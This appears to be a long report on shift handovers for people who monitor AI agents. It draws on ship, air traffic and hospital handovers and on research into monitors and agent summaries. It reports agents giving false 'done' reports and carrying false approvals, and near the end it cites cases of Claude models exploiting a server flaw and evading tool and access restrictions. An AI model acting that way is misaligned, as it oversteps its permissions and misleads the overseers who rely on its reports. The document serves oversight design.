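A long-running agent is always doing something, so the outgoing team can't wait for it to be idle before handing over. A better reason to wait is that someone on the team may have to make a decision in the next few minutes that depends on what they have been watching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists actions that can do serious harm, including deleting files, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data. Whether to wait during such an action depends on the stage it has reached.

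A deployment, in which an agent puts new software into use, is the closest to a ship's manoeuvre. The agent may release the new version to 5% of customers, wait ten minutes, and then release it to everyone if errors don't rise. The reviewer who saw the error rate beforehand is the best person to judge whether it has risen, so relief should wait until the ten minutes are over. But if the company plans to watch the new version for a whole day, the case is more like the engine repair. The outgoing team has to hand over partway through and write down the error rate at which the next team should restore the old version.

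A single payment takes seconds, so the team can let it finish or hold it until after the relief. A batch of 400 payments may take an hour, so the natural place to pause is between two payments. With a deletion, the important decision comes beforehand, because the team can no longer intervene once the files are gone. No team should approve a large deletion five minutes before the relief and leave the next team to find out whether the backup worked.

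Relief can also interrupt a reviewer's investigation. A reviewer ten minutes into a suspicious alert has a half-formed theory that is hard to pass on. But relief can't always wait for an investigation to end, since the OpenAI case mentioned earlier took more than two and a half hours.

A team could choose among three rules.

| Rule | If a deployment is under way at 4 pm | Main advantage | Main weakness |
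|---|---|---|---|
| Relief by the clock | The teams change over in the middle of it | People can plan their sleep and preparation | Relief can come at the worst moment |
| Relief at a task boundary | The outgoing team stays until the whole task ends | The new team inherits less unfinished work | Nobody knows when the shift will end |
| Relief by the clock with deferral | The outgoing team stays until the risky step ends, up to a limit | Hours stay predictable and most bad moments are avoidable | Someone has to decide what justifies waiting |

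Task boundaries work much worse for ending shifts than for scheduling reviews, because it is hard to predict when the agents will reach them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent complete a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together, and finished work is also easier to explain at a handover. But during the Fermat run, the agents finished one major theorem weeks ahead of that morning's estimate, and they could as easily have finished late. A team that had to wait for that theorem before being relieved could not have planned when to sleep.

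Handing over at a fixed time, but waiting if a risky action is under way, seems the best choice, as it is at sea, and it need not cause many delays. Suppose an agent takes 12 risky actions a day, one at a time, and each needs ten minutes of close attention. These take up 120 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so a handover at a fixed time has about an 8% chance of interrupting one. Over 30 handovers, the team would have to wait two or three times, for an average of five minutes each time.

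Quiet moments become rarer as the number of agents grows. If each of 20 agents spends 1% of its time on something risky, independently of the others, the chance that none is doing so at a given moment is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With 1,000 agents it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so a team waiting for a quiet moment would almost never get one.

Air traffic controllers face the same difficulty. During the handover that AVweb describes, a pilot reported that he could see the airport, and the outgoing controller cleared him to approach before continuing her briefing. SKYbrary advises beginning a handover when the situation is "clean", meaning that nothing abnormal is developing and every conflict has either a solution or a plan for one. Monitoring teams can use the same standard and change over while an agent is halfway through a deployment, as long as both teams understand the plan for reversing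 it.

The team can also create a quieter period by withholding approval for new risky actions during the half-hour overlap while the agents continue harmless work, or go further and pause an agent altogether. A ship's officers can't make the surrounding traffic wait. If a deployment can't be handed over, one member of the outgoing team can stay to finish it, provided everyone knows who is in charge of it.

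Deferral needs a limit, such as 30 minutes, after which the person who owns the run decides what to do. Without a limit, the team will be most exhausted on the busiest days. Deferral also lets a badly behaved agent influence when people change over, if it notices the pattern. At sea, the master may suspend the hours of rest for the immediate safety of the ship but must give the crew adequate rest as soon as practicable afterwards. A reviewer who stays 40 minutes late should likewise start the next shift later.

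### How monitoring wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", which affects how long anyone should monitor agents. Agents produce more than people can read and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the machine improves, so they are less prepared on the rare occasion when it fails.

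The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on people's approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent explanation teaches the agents to write fluent explanations. Later agents might become easier to approve without becoming any better. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't show that it has.

Some of the evidence for the main argument is directly about overseeing agents. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine gives people a document to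 judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect monitoring to be harder, but the paper doesn't show how fast professional monitors lose their skills, because it is mainly about people who oversee an agent while using it for their own work.

The argument concerns two problems, and short shifts, which it is often taken to support, address only one of them. Breaks and shorter shifts help with attention, which fades within hours. But someone who monitors agents for eight hours a day also loses skill over months from lack of practice, whether those hours come in one shift or two, and needs time away from monitoring to do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular unassisted practice, but they give no figures. For a team watching coding agents,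 one day a week of programming without AI would be a sensible first attempt.

The paper also suggests ways to notice when a reviewer is tiring. Reviews might get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or the reviewer might miss an error that the company planted. Either could trigger a break. This would extend the sea's fitness rule, which applies to the arriving officer, to the person already on duty. The paper admits that this is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know they are being timed may learn to leave the page open for longer.

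### The cost of changing over more often

Short shifts also mean more handovers, and each handover is a chance to lose information. If an agent runs for ten days, eight-hour shifts give about 30 handovers and four-hour shifts about 60. Suppose one item stays open throughout, such as a promise to send a customer a refund on the last day, and each handover independently has a 98% chance of preserving it. The chance that the last team still knows about the promise is then about 55% with eight-hour shifts and about 30% with four-hour shifts.

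| | Eight-hour shifts | Four-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers in ten days | About 30 | About 60 |
| Chance that the item survives | 0.98³⁰ = 0.55 | 0.98⁶⁰ = 0.30 |
| Extra staff time for a 30-minute overlap | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Overlap in total, for each post | 15 hours | 30 hours |

The 0.98 is invented, but the table shows how a loss that looks trivial on any one night builds up. A team that forgets one item in 50 would probably think it was doing well. To have a 90% chance of passing on the refund at all 30 handovers, it could forget only about one item in 285.

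With four-hour shifts, the loss at each handover would have to fall by half, to about 1%, just to match the eight-hour shifts. It might fall somewhat, since the outgoing people are fresher and have less to report, but halving it is a lot to expect, and the teams would still spend twice as much time overlapping. The difference is much smaller for an item that stays open for only a day, which would survive three handovers with probability 0.94 and six with probability 0.89.

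The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. A later team may rediscover a lost item by reading old notes, so the true figures would be better. Or a rushed handover may lose ten items together, which the calculation for a single item doesn't capture. The calculation also treats each handover as a fresh retelling. If the promise is in a lasting record that every team reads, nobody has to remember to pass it on, and the number of handovers matters much less.

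SKYbrary describes the same conflict in air traffic control, where people need regular breaks but every handover carries a risk. One option is to make shifts longer than the time anyone monitors continuously. A team of four could work for eight hours, with each member in turn stepping away from live approvals, perhaps for half an hour every two hours. Each time someone steps away, there is a small handover, but the three people who remain know the situation. The whole team then changes over three times a day instead of six.

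## Writing down the agent's open work

The handover record is the written account of unfinished work that the outgoing team gives the incoming team. Many of its headings come from the lists that officers and engineers go through at sea. An agent also has kinds of unfinished work that a ship doesn't, and these need their own headings.

### Translating the ship's lists

For an agent, the equivalent of the master's standing orders is the set of limits and prohibitions from the run's owner, such as a spending cap or a ban on deleting customer records. The record should link to the current text, because people tend to soften rules when they paraphrase them. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. The agent's standing instructions are files under version control, so several engineers can edit them and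 a reviewer returning from two days off can see what has changed.

For an agent, the equivalent of a ship's position and track is its progress against the plan. If the record contains only "60% done", the next team can't tell whether the agent is early or late. "71 programs moved, 78 planned" is also short, but it shows that the agent is behind, so the team knows to ask what went wrong.

For an agent, the equivalent of work on machinery is an action in progress. The record needs to show which parts of each action are finished and which are not. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to pay an invoice and send the receipt. At the handoff, it has paid the invoice but not sent the receipt. A successor that starts again will pay twice, and one that sees the payment and declares the task finished will leave the receipt unsent. The user has also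 confirmed which invoice to pay, so the successor can't choose another.

Deng and colleagues' software lists the remaining work before the successor proposes a plan, because a plan alone doesn't show what it omits. In an audit, even this software, built for the purpose, missed 6 of 68 outstanding obligations to change something. An outgoing team should likewise write its list before it hears what the incoming team intends to do.

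For an agent, the equivalent of a ship's equipment faults is broken tools and monitors. The entry should include when the fault began, because if a monitor was off for three hours, the activity from those hours remains unscreened even after the monitor is repaired.

In an agent handover, the expected hazards are the scheduled or irreversible actions due in the next shift. Many hazards at sea are marked on the chart, but an agent's are in its schedule and in other people's calendars. Each entry needs the time of the action, the last moment someone can stop it, and the person to call.

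### Items that a ship doesn't have

Credentials come first, because they determine how much damage an agent can do. The record should say what each important credential opens and when it expires, but never include the password or key itself, since many people will read the record. Each helper agent needs an entry that gives its purpose and the agent it works for, because a helper can keep spending money after the agent that started it has finished.

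Ships' officers talk to outsiders by radio, but an agent can write to hundreds of people in a shift, and their replies may arrive after the next team has taken over. The record should include only those messages that leave someone expecting something. It should also state which versions of the model and its instructions are in use, because a reviewer's experience with the agent may no longer apply if either has changed.

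Approvals that have been granted but not yet used are easy to record incorrectly. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines the summaries that agents write for themselves during context compaction. In one case, a man approved a renaming and then withdrew his approval, but the agent's summary still treated the approval as valid. Chu ran the next stage from that summary four times, and the agent went ahead with the renaming twice, but it never did so when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Of 42 false approvals that Chu traced, 18 followed a withdrawal and 21 followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything.

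On new tasks, at least 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's contained a false approval. These were small models on artificial tasks designed to induce this error, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But if 40 agents each compact their context seven times in a shift, a 1.3% rate would put false approvals in three or four of their 280 summaries. A team should therefore copy approvals from the system where people grant them. Each entry needs the approver's name, the exact action, any conditions and the expiry time.

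### How promises and doubts get lost

An officer who sees another ship through the window can't see what has been agreed with it. The London P&I Club's *StopLoss* (2013), a newsletter from a mutual insurer of ships, describes a collision that followed from such an agreement. A bulk carrier was near the end of a traffic separation scheme, a system of one-way lanes for ships. It was slowing to arrive on time at a pilot station and would soon make a large turn to starboard. A container ship was overtaking it very close on that side and not keeping clear, although the rules require an overtaking ship to do so. The bulk carrier's officer of the watch radioed the container ship, and they agreed that the bulk carrier would soon turn to starboard and the container ship would turn to port and pass on the other side.

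The relieving officer then arrived and the handover began. The outgoing officer, confident that both ships understood the plan, stopped monitoring the situation and did not make the agreed turn. The officer was still talking when the container ship hit the bulk carrier's starboard side, just forward of the bridge.

The insurer attributes the collision partly to complacency. It suggests that the officer should have watched the container ship until it was past and clear, and perhaps delayed the handover. This is a short account by the bulk carrier's own insurer, and the container ship's officers might have described the collision differently.

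When the relieving officer arrived, neither ship had carried out its part of the agreement. An entry such as "container ship will pass to port" would have hidden this. It would have been obvious from "Container ship close on our starboard side, has agreed to turn to port, has not turned. We have agreed to turn to starboard, have not turned." Nobody should have been writing notes at that moment, but the second wording would suit an agent's promises. If an agent emails a supplier that a data feed will be back by six, the record should include who promised what, by when, and whether they have done it.

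Doubts are even easier to lose because they may leave no trace. A reviewer who thinks an agent's error count looks oddly low has no alert to point to and may feel silly mentioning it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, offers another explanation. Liu built 56 small games with hidden rules, which were played either by a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything, or by a chain of eight agents that played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chains generally did about as well as the single agent had after four, and with two of the six models they did worse.

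The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, so lack of space was not the main problem. Some rules took several rounds to work out. The writers passed on their conclusions but left out the odd observations that would have revealed those rules, because no single writer knew that the observations mattered. A doubt at the end of a shift is often such an observation. If three teams in a row each notice the low error count and leave it out, nobody will know that it has lasted all day.

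When the writers could read the full history of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models in the games where they had lost most. A monitoring team can similarly go back to the original message or log entry for each open item instead of copying the line from the last team's record. Otherwise, omissions tend to last. With those two models, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time.

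A prohibition can lose force in a handoff even when the record still mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that nobody has approved sending a document to an outside company. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that can wait until after the document is sent, and the next agent asks to send it. The paper recommends four fields for any such prohibition: an explicit stop, the condition that would lift it, the person who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime.

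The researchers ran each of 64 handoffs, most of which had lost this information, through two models. The models chose the forbidden action 85% of the time, but never did so after the researchers added all four fields. Leaving out only the explicit stop raised the rate to 7%, while leaving out any one of the other three fields kept it at zero. The handoffs were designed to weaken the prohibition, so the 85% doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary work. The comparison is still a good reason to begin the entry with the word "stop".

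### On-call templates and agent journals

Engineers at software companies already take turns being on call. GitLab's guidance for them, *Handoffs and Continuity*, has five headings: current incidents, problems solved during the shift, false alarms, recent changes, and background the next engineer might not know. The outgoing engineer starts writing half an hour before the shift ends and then, if possible, talks the next engineer through the notes. GitLab warns that "everything was fine" is too vague and asks engineers to write what they checked.

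The guidance also shows, by accident, how details disappear. It first describes a payment program that keeps running out of memory. The engineer recommends considering a return to the previous version and calling a colleague, Marcus, if things get worse. The finished sample message further down the page omits Marcus and reduces an instruction to watch two named measurements for an hour to "monitor metrics closely". An engineer writing at the end of a long shift is likely to lose details in the same way.

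GitLab's headings don't cover credentials, unused approvals, helper agents or an agent's promises, so an agent monitoring team would have to add them.

Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a journal that an agent writes for other agents. Slack uses teams of agents to investigate security alerts, and the agent in charge records decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses as separate types of entry. This makes it harder for other agents to mistake a hypothesis for a fact. The danger is real, because an agent that reviewed 170,000 findings rated about 26% of them as less than plausible.

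A journal is less useful as a handover record because entries are added but never removed. A question from 9:32 stays there after someone answers it at 9:40, so an incoming team would have to read everything to find the questions still open. Monitoring teams need the journal for the history and a separate record of unfinished work. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a design for passing work between coding agents, similarly keeps the conversation, decisions and tasks in different files. A new agent starts with a short handoff file and opens only the parts of the log it needs.

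The evidence on whether fixed headings help is mixed. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models on 1,039 tasks. Structured notes helped all six find the relevant evidence and helped most of them continue the work. But Liu found that asking for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points did not improve the 300-character notes. Headings can remind a writer to look for something but can't supply an observation the writer never made. Their main advantage for a monitoring team is that an empty line under "approvals" prompts the reader to ask about them, which a paragraph that omits approvals does not.

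### How long the record should be

A complete record may be so long that nobody reads it, and a short one will leave things out. A record can also have both problems. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, experts judged more than 60% of what doctors passed on to be unnecessary and found almost half of the essential information missing. The experts may have disagreed about some items, but that alone can't explain figures this large.

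KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through 75 tasks and had other agents take over. The successors got either the files alone, the files and the complete log, or the files and notes. The median starting text was 87,000 characters with the log and about 10,000 with notes. Both totals include roughly 7,000 characters that every successor received, so the notes themselves were about 3,000 characters, or a page. With one model, successors needed a median of 99 steps with only the files, 41 with the log and 53 to 55 with notes, so the notes achieved more than three-quarters of the log's reduction in steps. With the other two models, they achieved between a third and just over half. Free-form notes did at least as well as structured ones.

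Liu's results also suggest that about a page of notes is enough. With one of the strongest models, lengthening the notes from 300 to 1,500 characters raised the average score from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5, but doubling that length brought no further gain. The readers in these tests were AI models, whose attention doesn't flag as a tired person's does, so the results give little reason to write longer notes for people.

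Software can draft much of the page. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had 13 students spend ten minutes playing a game set in a hospital and then write a report for a successor. The researchers estimated that reports combining the students' accounts with the game's logs would save a successor about three and a half times as much searching as the students' reports alone. A shorter version that focused on unfinished tasks would save about as much as an exhaustive one. The researchers calculated these savings rather than measuring them, because no successor continued the game.

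About a third of what the students wrote was advice and experience, such as which rooms to check first. A monitoring team could divide the work in the same way, with software filling in progress, credentials and helpers from the logs while people add reasons, promises and doubts. Bishop and colleagues needed a procedure to stop an older model from adding errors when it combined the two sources, but a newer model did just as well without the procedure.

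### A sample record for 40 agents

Suppose a parcel company is using 40 AI agents to move 120 internal programs from an old database to a new one, with three programs assigned to each agent. Joan Pryce is responsible for the run, and Tomasz Wilk leads the day team, which hands over to the evening team at 4 pm.

The team marks each entry as observed, inferred or unknown. An observed entry is something that someone has seen directly or found in a log, an inferred entry is a conclusion drawn from something observed, and an unknown entry is an unanswered question.

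| Item | Entry at 3:50 pm | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Standing orders | Version 6, in force since 9:20 am, bans deleting any old database without Pryce's approval | Observed |
| Model and instructions | Same model since Monday. Agents 38–40 have not restarted and still follow version 5, which has no such ban | Observed |
| Progress | 71 programs moved, 36 under way, 13 not begun. The plan had 78 moved by now | Observed |
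| Reason for the delay | The old database copies slowly during office hours | Inferred |
| Action in progress | Agent 7 began copying invoices at 11:30 am and had copied 62% by 3:40 pm | Observed |
| When it will finish | About 6:15 pm, if the speed holds | Inferred |
| Done, do not repeat | Agent 22 emailed 1,400 customers at noon about tonight's interruption | Observed |
| Irreversible action due | Agent 12 switches customer logins to the new database at 10 pm. Nobody can switch them back after 10:30 | Observed |
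| Way back | Does switching back still work? Last test on Tuesday | Unknown |
| Credentials | Agent 12's administrator key, which it needs for switching back, expires at 10:15 pm | Observed |
| Monitor off | Wilk turned off the copy checker for agents 20–24 at 1:10 pm after 14 alarms. Only the shift lead or Pryce may turn it on | Observed |
| Reason for the alarms | The checker is faulty. Wilk opened three of the copies and found nothing wrong | Inferred |
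| Unscreened work | Are the copies those agents have made since 1:10 pm correct? | Unknown |
| Promise made | Agent 18 told a supplier that its stock feed would be back by 6 pm. It is still down | Observed |
| Promise received | The supplier agreed to send a test file by 5 pm. It has not arrived | Observed |
| Approval pending | Agent 18 needs Pryce's permission to reconnect the feed. It asked at 2:30 pm | Observed |
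| Approval unused | Pryce has allowed agent 31 to delete one test database, and no other, before 8 pm | Observed |
| Stop | Agent 26 must not move payroll until the payroll manager agrees in writing. Until then, payroll stays where it is | Observed |
| Helpers | 11 are running, two of them for agent 33, which has finished | Observed |
| Purpose of those two | What are they still doing? | Unknown |
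| Doubt | Agent 9 has logged no errors today, while the others average six. Is its error log working? | Unknown |
| All other agents | The 25 not named above had no alerts and normal spending at 3:40 pm | Observed |

The record takes about two minutes to read, and several of its entries matter more when read together. The 10:15 expiry comes before the 10:30 deadline for switching back, a problem that is easy to miss when reading either entry alone. The promise to restore the feed by six depends on a request that Pryce hasn't answered. The new ban on deletion doesn't apply to three of the agents, and the day team should correct that before it leaves.

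The marks are most useful for the copy checker. Without them, Wilk might have written "checker off, false alarms", and the evening team would have had no reason to look further. With them, the team can see that he reached this conclusion, which may well be right, after opening only three copies.

### Choosing which agents to talk about

If the two teams have ten minutes to discuss 40 agents, each agent gets 15 seconds. It makes more sense to brief by exception, discussing only the agents that need it and leaving the rest to the record. An agent needs discussion if it could do serious and irreversible harm before the next relief, if an outsider is relying on it to do something at a set time, if part of its monitoring is off, or if someone on the outgoing team is uneasy about it.

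In the sample, agents 12 and 38–40 could do irreversible harm, agent 18 has made a promise to a supplier, agents 20–24 are working without the copy checker, and there is a doubt about agent 9. These 11 agents make up only five topics, so each topic gets two minutes. Agent 31 may also delete something permanently, but only a test database, so a line in the record is enough. Agent 26 needs no discussion either, because its entry already lists everything the evening team has to do.

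This kind of briefing can go wrong in hospitals. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, senior doctors observed 38 handoffs between junior doctors who were using a standard format. In 10, the juniors did not prioritize the sickest patients, and in 12 they did not plan for what might go wrong. Nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* found handoffs most useful when they focused on problems and what to expect next.

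For agent 12, the day team should therefore start with the danger and the plan, and leave the history of the login system until later. The plan is for the evening team to renew the key and test the way back before 10 pm. If the test fails, the team should call Pryce and postpone the switch. If the switch goes ahead and customers can't log in by 10:10, the team should switch them back.

Briefing by exception relies on the outgoing team to recognise the exceptions, but an incoming team that has already looked at the live system can add other agents to the list.

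## Checking the account against the evidence

A briefing can be honest and thorough and still be wrong, because the people handing over may be mistaken. On 8 November 2018, two officers on the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad spent eight minutes handing over the watch and agreed that a brightly lit object ahead was stationary. It was a loaded oil tanker, and the frigate collided with it eight minutes after the handover ended. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) reconstructs the night from interviews, radio recordings and data from both ships.

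### The lights near the terminal

The frigate was sailing south through the Hjeltefjord, near Bergen, at about 17 knots on a clear, calm night. Seven of the 137 people on board were on the bridge, two of them trainees. A trainee officer, who had come on watch at 02:24, navigated the ship throughout the handover and up to the collision. The officer of the watch supervised and remained responsible.

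The tanker, Sola TS, had loaded crude oil at the Sture terminal. It began moving away from the quay at 03:36, so slowly that the movement was hard to see from the frigate. Its crew was still securing equipment on deck under strong lights, which obscured the dimmer navigation lights that show which way a ship is heading. At 03:45 the tanker's pilot, the local navigator guiding it out, announced the departure by radio. The frigate's radio was on the right channel, but nobody on its bridge took in the message. The two officers were just starting their handover, and the trainee, who wasn't fluent in Norwegian, usually left the radio to the officer of the watch.

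The officers discussed three northbound ships that the frigate's radar was tracking to port. They also saw bright lights to starboard, near the terminal, and wondered whether these came from a quay, a fish farm or an offshore platform. They never decided which, but both felt sure the object was stationary and close to shore.

The tanker's name was available to them through the automatic identification system (AIS), which most ships use to broadcast their name, position, course and speed to other ships' screens. The outgoing officer had selected a symbol near the lights and read "Sola TS". The investigators couldn't establish when this happened, or whether the officer passed the name on and the relieving officer failed to take it in. The relieving officer remembered only a blue mark that looked like the symbol for a fixed installation.

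The screen also seemed to confirm that the object wasn't moving, because it showed no speed arrow beside the symbol. But the system drew arrows only for ships that someone had activated on the screen, and neither officer knew this at the time. Nobody had activated the tanker, so it would have had no arrow at any speed.

The relieving officer took over at 03:53. At about 03:59 the officer noticed that the object was closer to the frigate's path than expected, and ordered a small turn to port to leave more room. At 03:59:56 the tanker's pilot called the frigate and gave the tanker's name. The officer didn't recognise it and thought one of the three northbound ships was calling. When the pilot told the frigate to turn to starboard immediately, the officer refused, because turning that way seemed to lead straight towards the object. The ships collided at 04:01:15. Seven of the frigate's crew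 suffered minor injuries, and the frigate later ran aground and sank.

According to the investigators, full starboard rudder at 04:00:37, 38 seconds before impact, would still have prevented the collision. The relieving officer therefore had about 40 seconds to act after the pilot's call. If the officer had learned during the handover that the lights near the terminal were called Sola TS, the call alone might have corrected the mistake.

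### How the guess turned off the checks

The officers' guess was reasonable when they made it. In April 2019 the investigators repeated the voyage with the same tanker and a sister ship of the frigate. At first the tanker's lights looked like an extension of the terminal's. Even after the tanker had turned north, observers could make out its navigation lights only through binoculars, and only if they were looking for them. The officers' mistake was to pass the guess on as fact, which made the checks that would have corrected it seem unnecessary.

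Tracking was the first check to fail. The frigate's system sounded collision alarms only for ships that someone had chosen to track, and there seemed no point in tracking what looked like a quay. The system could also track ships automatically, but crews normally turned this off near the coast because it set off so many useless alarms. No alarm sounded for the tanker. Between 03:56 and 03:59 the crew acknowledged five alarms for other ships, all of them tracked ships on the port side that the officer already knew about.

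The rest of the bridge team could also have been a check. After taking over, the relieving officer told them about the three northbound ships and asked them to report anything else they saw, but didn't mention the lit object, so nobody had a particular reason to watch it.

New evidence then did not change the officer's mind. The lights grew brighter, but they would have done so whether the frigate was approaching a platform or a ship was approaching the frigate. The radar also showed a gap between the object and the shore. This was much better evidence, because a gap that keeps growing means the object is moving, but the officer supposed that the frigate had just come close enough for the gap to become visible.

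Others on the bridge interpreted the lights differently. The port lookout thought they came from a quay, and still believed just after the collision that the frigate had hit one. The officer's assistant saw a square platform. The helmsman understood that it was a ship. These different interpretations should have been a warning that the team had not identified the object, but nobody compared them.

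The helmsman assumed that the officers could see the ship on their screens and that a lookout had reported it, and expected the two ships to pass safely. Nobody had told the helmsman to report ships that others were responsible for finding, and the investigators concluded that the helmsman had done what anyone could expect of a conscript. A junior reviewer who notices something odd in an agent's log may likewise keep quiet, assuming that the shift lead has already seen it. Shift leads can avoid this by asking each person what they think an unidentified item is, starting with the most junior. If someone had asked that on the frigate, somebody would probably have said "ship" within seconds.

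### Other causes of the collision

Only one lookout was keeping watch from 03:41 to 03:59 because the lookouts and the helmsman were taking turns to go down for a meal. Standing instructions said that a lone lookout should watch from the starboard side, but this one was to port. The investigators couldn't say whether a second lookout would have made a difference, because the port and starboard positions both had a good view ahead.

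Meanwhile, the officer's assistant was also handing over, from 03:49 to 03:56, and the trainees were practising how to take bearings on landmarks. The U.S. Navy's rule against relieving two key people in the same area at once would have separated the officers' handover from the assistants'. A monitoring team could adopt that rule and also keep meals and training out of the overlap.

Many of the other causes had nothing to do with the handover. The relieving officer had qualified only eight months earlier, had spent part of that time ashore, and was responsible for training two people that night. Accident Investigation Board Norway connects this with a shortage of navigators, which had led the Norwegian Navy to qualify officers sooner than before. The frigate was receiving AIS signals but not sending its own, so the tanker's crew couldn't see its name and lost two and a half minutes before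 making contact. Nobody on the tanker had tracked the frigate on radar. The tanker's deck lights hid the signal lamp that its master used to warn the frigate. When the pilot got through, he didn't explain that he was on the tanker leaving the terminal.

The frigate had reported to the area's traffic centre at 02:38, but the operator forgot to track it. Later the operator zoomed in on the terminal to see whether the tanker had room to turn, which left the frigate off the main screen. The operator was working their first night shift after a long break and had been awake since the previous morning.

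The investigators made 15 safety recommendations, nine to the Navy and six to others, and none is specifically about relieving the watch. Better questions during the handover might have saved the frigate, but an AIS signal or a traffic centre that was following it might also have done so.

### Why an agent's summary is only a lead

An agent's account of its own work has the same weakness as the officers' account of the lights. The agent writes its summary from the same context it used to do the work. If it mistakes an unfinished backup for a finished one, it will carry on as though the backup exists and report that it does. The report will match the agent's behaviour, but this isn't evidence that the backup exists, because both come from the same mistake.

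Suppose a group of agents finishes 95 of every 100 tasks and reports all 95 as done. It admits two of the five failures and reports the other three as done. Of the 98 tasks reported as done, 95 really are, or 97%. A team that ignored the reports and assumed every task was done would be right 95% of the time, so the reports add very little. If someone looked up the actual result of each task and caught nine out of ten false reports, 99.7% of the remaining claims would be true. These numbers are invented, but the reports are a weak check whenever the agent is likely to say "done" after a failure.

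The agents' statements are still useful as leads. The two failures the agents admitted are worth following up at once, and the team can use a claim that the backup finished to work out which file to look for. Evidence for a claim should look different if the claim is false. The size and date of the backup file would be different if the backup hadn't finished, but an agent might write "backup finished" either way.

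An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. A summary that doesn't mention a missing file reads just like the summary of a run in which nothing went wrong. Asking an agent to list everything that blocked its work takes little effort and is worth doing, but the team still needs to search the logs for obstacles that the list omits.

### How well software finds what an agent left out

Nobody can read a whole shift's logs for 40 agents, so a monitoring team will want software to find the important lines. AgentMonBench, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how well AI models do this for software work. It has three tests with 100 cases each. In two, the model examines a finished program, and in the third it reads the record of a session between an agent and a user.

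| Test | How the researchers made the cases | What the monitor has to find | Best score, without and with the evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They deleted 484 requirements from the documents that describe what the programs should do | Important behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers | 0.49 and 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | They changed five behaviours in each program in ways that its existing tests did not catch | What each change does | 0.69 and 0.73 |
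| FeedbackTrace | They took real sessions in which a user later objected to something, and cut off the record before the objection | The agent's decision that most needed the user's confirmation | 0.51 and 0.52 |

Scores run from zero to one. Two other AI models graded these answers, and human reviewers checked the answer key. In 40 of 48 comparisons, the graders agreed on whether the evidence graph helped, so small differences in the scores don't mean much.

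The evidence graph is the researchers' method for organising the material before a monitor reads it. A program builds it by fixed rules, without an AI model. The program groups each request in a session with the agent's actions and reply. It then groups these units by task and links each task to any earlier one it refers to. Each unit keeps its place in the original record, so a person can go from the monitor's finding to the lines behind it. Without this, an incoming team would only be replacing the agent's unsupported summary with the monitor's.

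The graph helped more with finding evidence than with interpreting it. In the recorded sessions, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases without the graph and 37% to 61% with it, and every model improved. With the graph, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.49 for locating the changed code in SilentSwap but 0.16 for explaining the changes, so someone on the team still has to read the lines and decide what they mean.

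The task was harder with longer sessions. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% among the shortest third to 42% among the longest third. The graph raised the latter figure to 53%. An agent that works for a whole shift can leave a much longer record than these sessions, which is a good reason to search it in sections.

These results could understate or overstate how well monitoring works in practice. Models newer and stronger than the eight tested may do better. But the recorded sessions include only problems that users noticed and objected to, and the ones they missed may be harder to find. Every session also contained a problem, so the scores for finding it don't show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm during a shift without problems. A team can use such a monitor to decide what to read first, but a lack of alerts is weak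 evidence that nothing is wrong.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it, though five selected cases can't establish a success rate. In one task, a test of the connection to an outside service had passed, but the records contained only a saved response from earlier and no live request. A reviewer reading the raw log would have found a genuine "passed" entry and could have wrongly concluded that the connection had been tested live.

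### Actions that went unnoticed

Some mistakes don't show up in a summary because the agent completed its task, but in a way nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A supervisor who read only that the data had arrived would have no reason to ask how the agent got it.

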